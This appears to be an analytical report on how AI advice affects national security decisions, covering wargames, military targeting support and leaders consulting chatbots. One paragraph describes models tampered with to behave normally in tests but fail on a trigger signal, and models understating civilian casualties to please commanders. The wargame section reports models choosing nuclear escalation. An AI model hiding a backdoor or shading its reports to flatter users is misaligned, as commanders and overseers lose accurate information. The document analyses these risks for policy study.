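One proposal for guarding against both automation bias and groupthink is a "challenge function", an institutional duty to question recommendations before anyone acts on them. An analyst or a separate office would have to ask what evidence a recommendation depends on, which options it leaves out and what information the model could not have had. Because the job would require these questions, a junior official who might otherwise look obstructive could ask them without having to justify doing so.

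Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements did not reflect how limited the underlying intelligence was, and it stressed the need for effective challenge. According to Hughes and colleagues, Britain responded by creating a professional head of intelligence assessment, whose office now sets common analytical standards. Some participants in their study wanted to use AI to challenge draft assessments or another model's output.

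The intelligence failure over Iraq shows what can happen when assessments are not challenged enough, but it does not show that a formal duty to challenge them would have prevented it. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. According to Israeli press reports, the unit's head circulated warnings in the weeks before Hamas attacked in October 2023, and senior commanders did not act on them. The unit seems to have done its job, but it could not make commanders listen. This one case also does not show how often such a unit is right, since its job is to object even when the prevailing view is correct.

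The experimental evidence is also mixed. Assigned criticism helped the students in Schweiger's experiment, but Chiang and colleagues' AI devil's advocates did not significantly reduce reliance on a program's wrong advice. Nobody appears to have tested a standing duty to challenge AI recommendations inside an intelligence agency or a defence ministry.

An agency could run such a test in a training exercise. It could plant errors in half of the AI recommendations, assign a challenger to only some of the teams, and record how many errors each team stopped and how many sound recommendations it rejected. The agency should also record whether each challenge changed the decision, because the warning in the Israeli case did not.

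Time also limits how well an office can challenge AI-assisted judgements, and an office that must challenge all of them will soon reduce the task to filling in a form. Suppose an office has 40 working hours a week and receives 400 judgements. It can spend six minutes on each, or two hours on each of 20. Two hours would be enough to open the original reports and discover that two apparently separate sources are the same. If the office chose some of the 20 for their importance and the rest at random, analysts could not assume that a routine judgement would escape review.

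### A model that plays and a model that advises

Research on AI in military planning consists largely of wargames in which a model makes the decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated similar teams. Their decisions broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and the models' choices varied by model and game setup.

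The simulated discussions were the weakest part. When the researchers had a model write the players' conversation, the players agreed to a degree that the researchers called farcical. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome. A planning staff would learn very little from such a simulation about how a divided foreign cabinet might argue.

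The George Mason exercise on Taiwan was much smaller. It had only one human council and one AI council, so any difference between their choices could have come from who happened to sit on the human council.

Newer models still seem prone to aggression. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model chose to surrender or fully accommodate its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. No people played the same games, so the experiment cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. The models may also have treated the crisis as a contest to win, which is reasonable in a game but would be terrible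 in a real nuclear crisis. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

None of this directly shows what happens when a model advises a person. Suppose that, left to itself, a council would escalate in a share c of crises, that the model recommends escalation in a share m, and that the council gives way to the model in a share w of their disagreements, whichever side favours escalation. The council with an adviser then escalates in

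c + w(m − c)

of crises. If c is 20 per cent, m is 60 and w is 30, the council escalates 32 per cent of the time. That is a serious increase, but far below the 60 per cent that a wargame with the model in charge would report. If the council distrusts the model completely, w is zero and the model's aggression makes no difference.

Wargames between models estimate only m. Estimating w requires people who make the decision themselves, with and without a model's advice, preferably including some advice that the researchers know is bad. The Carnegie workshop on a blockade had human participants but only an imaginary adviser. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had both participants and an adviser, but it asked members of the public to identify aircraft. Even a good estimate of w would not show whether the model's list of options determines what the council argues about.

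Software for a better test already exists. IQT Labs, part of a CIA-backed investment firm, developed Snow Globe, which lets people or language models take any role in a discussion-based wargame. The CIA's *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 69, No. 4 (Extracts, December 2025)* includes an article on using it with both human and AI players. Researchers could use Snow Globe to keep the same crisis and the same human president, and change only whether the national security adviser is a person, a model or a person who has consulted a model.

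### When decision support fails

According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, military decision-support systems have attracted little scrutiny because they leave the final choice to a commander. The Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy, 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets, but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action for a person to approve.

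Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that military AI systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, analysts ask a system for targets, and it combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list with estimates of civilian harm. An officer picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the officer asks for options that use only the aircraft already nearby, and the system warns that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer can weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. They have a real choice, and the system has given them information they need to make it, but they are unlikely to ask about a target it ranked fortieth, or about jamming the target's communications if it offered only strikes.

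The memo separates technical failures from institutional ones. On the technical side, an enemy could corrupt the training data or send false sensor readings. Someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but fails when it receives a particular signal. A model could also learn the wrong lesson without any interference, for example by preferring low-value targets because they are easier to confirm, or by understating civilian casualties because its users hope for a low figure. On the institutional side, officers may check less, accept whatever fits their expectations, and lose the skill to make the assessment themselves.

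Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments and that these failures could plausibly affect military systems. That is a reason to test the systems, but it does not show how often they fail in the field. For strategic analysis, the most important example may be a system that understates casualties to please a commander, because this resembles what Allen and Peterson measured in their merger study and the commander would have no reason to complain about the answer.

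Their recommendations include naming one person as accountable for each engagement, keeping a readable record of the model's reasoning, and requiring careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. The last recommendation conflicts with armies' reason for buying the systems, which is speed. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. In exercises, about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If the 20 people divided those decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Nobody can trace a target back through intercepts and satellite images in that time, so an army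 has to choose between careful review and most of the increase in speed.

Other CSET research suggests that the institution matters as much as the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot air defence system with the US Navy's Aegis. The Army relied heavily on Patriot's automatic mode, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Navy gave its crews more responsibility for deciding what Aegis should do by itself. Both systems can track and engage aircraft automatically, so the comparison supports the view that training and doctrine affect how people oversee a machine.

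It does not prove that the Navy's approach is safer. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. A rule that gave people more control would not have helped, because the crew made the error.

In each of these failures, a crew had minutes to identify a single aircraft. A planning staff has weeks to decide whether to escort gas tankers to Taiwan, and more people can object. But the staff also gets less feedback. The Army knew within hours that it had hit friendly aircraft, whereas planners may never find out that a model's estimate of Beijing's intentions was wrong. Evidence from air defence is therefore a better guide to how people behave under time pressure than to how well they would examine a strategy.

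### Claims that secrecy keeps outsiders from testing

Hughes and colleagues state that they could not discuss how far British assessment bodies had already adopted AI because their report was unclassified. The same restriction prevents outsiders from checking most of the relevant claims, including whether the CIA's AI-assisted report met the agency's standards, how many errors reviewers removed from the draft, and whether those errors differed from the ones in an ordinary analyst's work. The agency may have good answers, but Ratcliffe and Ellis did not give them in their speeches.

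Ratcliffe said that only the CIA could have carried out the technology-enabled search for an American airman in Iran. The rescue has been made public, but not how any particular tool contributed to it. Even if AI found the airman, locating a person is a different task from judging what a government intends, and the CIA has published no comparable success in strategic assessment.

The assurance that people still decide is equally hard to test from outside. It could describe a commander who rejects one recommendation in five after reading the evidence, or one who approves them all in 72 seconds each. The agencies could distinguish between these cases by checking their own logs for how long people spent on each recommendation and how often they changed it. They could publish those figures as yearly averages without revealing targets or sources. The averages would not show whether people were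 right to change a recommendation, so someone with a security clearance would have to review the cases to find out.

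## Who gains influence over government leaders when AI gives advice?

An agency's logs can show how its staff used AI, but not why a president listened to one official and ignored another. Political scientists studied that question long before leaders could use chatbots, and their theories predict different effects when fewer people can reach the leader.

### How leaders organise advice

George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that presidents use disagreement between their officials instead of suppressing it. In multiple advocacy, advocates from different parts of the government hold a structured, balanced debate. The president must ensure that each main option has an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect the choice. George identified nine types of fault in American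 decisions about intervention and escalation.

In the Taiwan example, the treasury might argue for government insurance of the gas tankers. If the treasury is excluded from the meeting, George's theory predicts that nobody will defend that option, even if the naval planners are honest and competent. A crisis makes this more likely because there is less time for debate just when the president most needs to hear several sides.

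Adding advocates also has drawbacks. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which re-examines the idea after three decades of research, warns of both destructive conflict between advisers and excessive conformity. It finds that devil's advocates help somewhat, despite serious difficulties in putting the idea into practice.

The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders emphasises bargaining more than debate. In Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), the transcript of a talk about her book, she argues that presidents deal constantly with officials, legislators and officers who can reward or punish them, whereas voters get a say only every few years. President Obama's advisers disagreed widely about sending more troops to Afghanistan in 2009, but they all sat in the front row when he announced the decision. Saunders says these insiders can make it easier to go to war, but they also expose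 failing policies and alert the public when something goes badly wrong.

Her theory implies that narrower access weakens those constraints, but not that war always becomes more likely. Democratic presidents often appoint hawks to avoid looking weak, and then have to listen to them. A president who cut out the hawks might therefore avoid a war, though cutting out the doves might lead to one.

*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* supports the idea that it matters which advisers remain. In its records of American meetings, the more that hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. Leaders can also shape the discussion by choosing who attends. Lyndon Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from meetings on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

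In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost explains why a leader might accept worse information. Officials who share information and deliberate together give better advice, but they are also better placed to embarrass or even remove the leader. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) reviews the book and describes its three main types of system. In integrated systems, defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials check one another's advice. In siloed systems, each agency reports separately to the leader, so biased advice can go unchallenged. In fragmented systems, the leader shuts officials out, and they have less reason to produce useful information.

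In Jost's data, which cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015, leaders with integrated systems achieved their goals in international crises more often than other leaders did. The systems may not be the cause, because leaders who trust their officials enough to let them work together may also differ in other ways. Mastro adds that officials may lack good information themselves, and that leaders can misread accurate information because it conflicts with their beliefs.

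A chatbot seems to free leaders from only part of Jost's trade-off. It can answer questions at any hour and cannot resign in protest, testify to Congress or lead a coup, so leaders who distrust their officials have the strongest reason to consult one. But a public chatbot lacks access to the secret reports those officials hold, and it cannot give a leader political cover by showing support in public.

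### Four routes to influence

AI could change who influences a leader in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | Who is likely to gain | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader consults a model directly | The leader, and the model's supplier | The leader asks departments fewer questions, or changes position after using the model and before hearing from officials |
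| A gatekeeper controls the tool and its questions | The chief of staff or national security adviser | Options that departments proposed are missing from the list that reaches the leader |
| One agency or supplier controls the data and the system | That agency or supplier | Recommendations change with the system, and the leader's decisions change with them |
| Junior staff and small agencies can afford more analysis | Those staff and agencies, if somebody reads their work | The leader adopts more proposals that began with them |

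### When leaders ask the chatbot themselves

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in an August 2025 interview that he often used AI for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite" (quoted in Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). After critics objected, his spokesperson said that he did not enter sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*.

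A second opinion from a chatbot adds a source of advice, and asking it for the opposite view is similar to using a devil's advocate. The ban on sharing sensitive information with the chatbot also limits which advice it can replace. It could compare other countries' pension rules, for instance, but could not assess a secret report on Russian submarines. Kristersson's remarks do not show whether any answer changed a policy, or whether he stopped asking his officials such questions.

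In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced criticism for publishing an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side in a political dispute. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). If he already held the position, Gemini gave him a public argument for it but did not influence his choice. A record of when leaders consult a model would help to distinguish advice from justification of positions they already held.

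President Trump has confirmed that he uses AI but, Han reports, would not say how. The most detailed account is from Time magazine, quoted at length in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). When Elon Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025, Trump spent hours questioning Musk's chatbot, Grok. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and celebrations broke out. Officials said he thought afterward that Grok was ingenious.

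This account is the closest public evidence of a chatbot advising a leader before a military operation, but it does not show that the chatbot's answer affected the order. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, and the account does not include what he intended before he asked. It also relies on the memories of unnamed officials.

The effect on Trump's confidence may matter more for later decisions. Suppose he had thought Grok was equally likely to be an excellent judge of foreign reactions, right 90 per cent of the time, or an ordinary one, right 70 per cent of the time. One correct prediction should raise the chance that Grok was excellent only from 50 to 56 per cent. The prediction was also hard to get wrong, because "many" people could celebrate even if most of the country was frightened or angry. Its success is very weak evidence of whether Grok could judge how Iran would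 respond to an attack.

### A memo that nobody asked for in time

In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Tufts University professor Alex de Waal describes asking Anthropic's model Claude for a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president. He asked it to use only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier and to set out the possible results of joining an Israeli attack that began with killing Iran's supreme leader.

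Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. It gave a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a prolonged regional war, 35 to 45 per cent of a stalemate in which hardliners grew stronger, and 10 to 15 per cent of a rapid political collapse. It judged a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards nearly impossible. It also predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting to see how the fighting developed, and Iran later did so.

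De Waal checked that all the memo's sources met the date cutoff, but that doesn't rule out the model having had access to later news as well. When he wrote the request, De Waal already knew that the war had happened, and he specifically asked about the risks of retaliation. A fairer test would collect memos on many possible operations before anyone knew the results, including some that later turned out well.

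The exercise shows what advice a model could offer, but not how that advice would have affected a president. De Waal says he does not know what advice Trump received from his national security adviser or whether Trump listened. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, Trump's own officials had already warned him about Hormuz, so Claude's memo would have been one more warning for him to accept or dismiss.

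Trump asked Grok how people would react to Maduro's fall, while de Waal asked Claude about the dangers of an attack. Each got an answer to the question he asked. Someone who chooses a leader's questions can therefore influence the advice without editing the answers.

### The person who writes the questions

George wanted the national security adviser to act as the "custodian-manager" of the debate, finding and correcting its faults. He argued that this person should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. A custodian who favours one option has a reason to leave the others without a good advocate.

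Governments already break this rule without AI. Marco Rubio, for example, is both Trump's national security adviser and his secretary of state, so he manages the debate while running one of the departments that take part in it. An AI system in his office would give him control over another stage of the process.

CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, which Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias wrote before Trump's second term began, proposes a language-model system for the council. Outgoing and incoming staff would archive the council's decision memos and its summaries of conclusions, which record debates between agencies. A supplier would adapt a language model to this archive and combine it with new intelligence estimates. The model would summarise past debates and draft questions for the departments, and the departments' answers would help policy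 teams prepare options. Jensen and Macias say the system would streamline experts' work without replacing them, and that suppliers could already build it.

The proposal could help with George's first task. Staff searching the archive might find that an earlier council had considered government insurance for merchant ships, and therefore invite the treasury. But a summary of conclusions probably records what was agreed more fully than the arguments that were rejected, so a model adapted to such records could make an old consensus look stronger than it was.

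Control over the questions is the larger risk. If the staff ask the navy how many escorts a convoy needs and the treasury only what the escorts will cost, the treasury has no obvious place to mention insurance. Every department will have answered, but the leader may still be offered only different sizes of convoy.

A government could test whether a gatekeeper is narrowing a leader's options by letting each department write its own question to the same model, using the same documents. Suppose the gatekeeper's question produces five options, and the departments' questions together produce those five and four more. The staff can then ask the gatekeeper why the four were missing. Some may be foolish, and a president cannot consider everything, but the gatekeeper should have to give a reason.

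The proposal doesn't show that any of this has happened, and no government has published results from a system like it. The historical cases of exclusion, such as Humphrey's, involved people who controlled the guest list, not the software. The meeting with Musk is a closer parallel because the chatbot's owner was present while the president used it, but it is unclear from the published account whether Musk suggested any of the questions.

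### The agency or company behind the system

The Carnegie workshop raised the possibility that the agency with the best system would gain influence over the others. A commercial supplier could also gain influence, because it can change the model's behaviour for every agency at once. An update that made the model more cautious about military action could alter memos on Taiwan, Iran and Venezuela in the same week, even if the supplier did not intend to influence policy.

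In October 2026, Democratic lawmakers questioned Trump's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy and warned that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). No published evidence shows that a supplier has deliberately changed an answer to influence a head of government. Outsiders would find such a change hard to detect because they see neither the leader's questions nor the company's instructions to its model.

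An agency can check for accidental changes in an AI's advice more easily. It could keep 50 past questions with their original documents and ask them again after every update. Suppose the old version changes its recommendation on two of the 50 when asked twice, and the new version differs from the old one on 12. The documents are the same, so the update probably accounts for about ten of those 12 changes. The agency would still have to find out whether the new recommendations are better and whether anybody acted on them.

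### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the companies that supply these models argued in public about how much power people should give to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decided less well.

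Leaders at rival companies objected to the idea. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios the expectation of a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it. An Anthropic spokesperson said Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

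Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination. He argued that the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control to position themselves commercially and politically while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. Castro notes that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's.

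Most of the remarks that Mills quotes concern particular uses of AI, which supports Amodei's distinction. A remark from a 2024 essay fits it less well. In that essay, Amodei described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their judgements about what to reward in people. But he presented this as one possibility, and said that those judgements could derive from human values. The claim about employees' views is harder to assess, because the sources are anonymous and Mills does not say how many employees hold those views.

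Strategic advice falls between the two sides of Amodei's distinction. An AI can write an entire memo on a blockade, but that memo may largely determine what a government does. The comparison with cars that supporters of delegation often make is also weaker here, because blockades, unlike crashes, are too rare for useful statistics. A leader could therefore keep every formal power, as all these executives say they want, and still depend on advice whose record nobody can check.

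### Can AI give small agencies a voice?

AI could also spread influence more widely. George's second task was to make up for differences in advocates' resources, and a model can do part of this for little money. A transport department with two analysts could use a model to examine the navy's 200-page escort plan, notice that it leaves out insurance, and draft an alternative before the meeting.

Analysis is only one of the resources an advocate needs. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* lists others in a note, including access to the president, the trust of senior officials, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the media. AI supplies none of these, so the transport department may write an excellent paper and still have nobody at the meeting to defend it.

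The extra papers can even make things worse for small agencies. Suppose the president's staff can read 20 papers a week. Before AI, large departments send 18 and small agencies send two, so the staff read them all. With AI, the large departments send 40 and the small agencies send 20. The staff would read about seven papers from small agencies if they chose at random, but none if they read the large departments' papers first.

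The public evidence for this route is thin. IBTimes UK's *'Most Staff Use It'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the words "Claude responded" appeared in a defence bill summary from the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a member of Congress. Luna defended the use of AI and said that most staff use it. An office that can summarise a long bill by itself may depend less on the committee that wrote it. But the incident shows only that staff used a model and left those words in the summary, not that the office won an amendment or changed a vote.

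A better test would track proposals from the agencies that started them to the leader's decision. If small agencies started 5 per cent of the proposals a leader adopted before AI and 15 per cent afterwards, they would probably have gained influence. Researchers would need to check that large departments had not begun sending their own ideas through small agencies.

### When politics narrows the advice

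Leaders can lose advisers for reasons unrelated to AI. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, describes a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances in *What They Want to Hear* (Lawfare, July 2026).

In early 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to invade the United States. The council concluded that it had not. Curlee reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. The acting chair refused, and Gabbard removed him. Curlee also reports that the CIA retracted 19 finished assessments, and that the administration fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency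 over bomb damage assessments that contradicted the president. In August 2025, Gabbard revoked 37 security clearances, which Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025) also reported.

Curlee argues that such punishments affect far more people than those who lose their jobs. An analyst who sees a colleague dismissed for an unwelcome conclusion may soften their own without being told to. The range of advice could shrink while the number of advisers stays the same, and measures based on headcounts or speaking time would miss the change.

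The administration says it is restoring objectivity and ending the use of intelligence as a political weapon. Curlee accepts that a CIA review found real problems in an earlier assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, including a rushed timetable and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. She replies that a bipartisan Senate committee had endorsed the assessment, and that correcting its faults did not require a criminal investigation or the loss of people's livelihoods.

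She writes as a participant with a strong view, and she links the firings to the Iran war more firmly than the evidence allows. She says nobody was willing to forecast such crises, but the reported warning about Hormuz suggests at least one official was.

Curlee (2026), in *The Censorship Machine*, says that the administration sidelined 160 National Security Council staff on loan from other agencies in its first week, in January 2025. That was almost 11 months before the Pentagon opened its AI website to staff, and more than a year before the CIA announced its AI co-workers, so AI advice can hardly have caused those departures. Causation could run the other way, since a leader who has lost or dismissed his specialists has more reason to ask a chatbot.

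Politics can also reduce the number of advisers a leader relies on, so comparing the number before and after AI adoption would attribute some of the effects of politics to the software. Suppose that White House staff start using an AI system for trade decisions but not for energy decisions. Over the next year, the effective number of advisers falls from eight to four on trade and from eight to five on energy. If political pressure was equal in both areas, AI accounts for only one of the four advisers lost on trade. But comparing the two areas is misleading if the White House introduced AI first where it trusted officials least, because that distrust could also have reduced the number of advisers.
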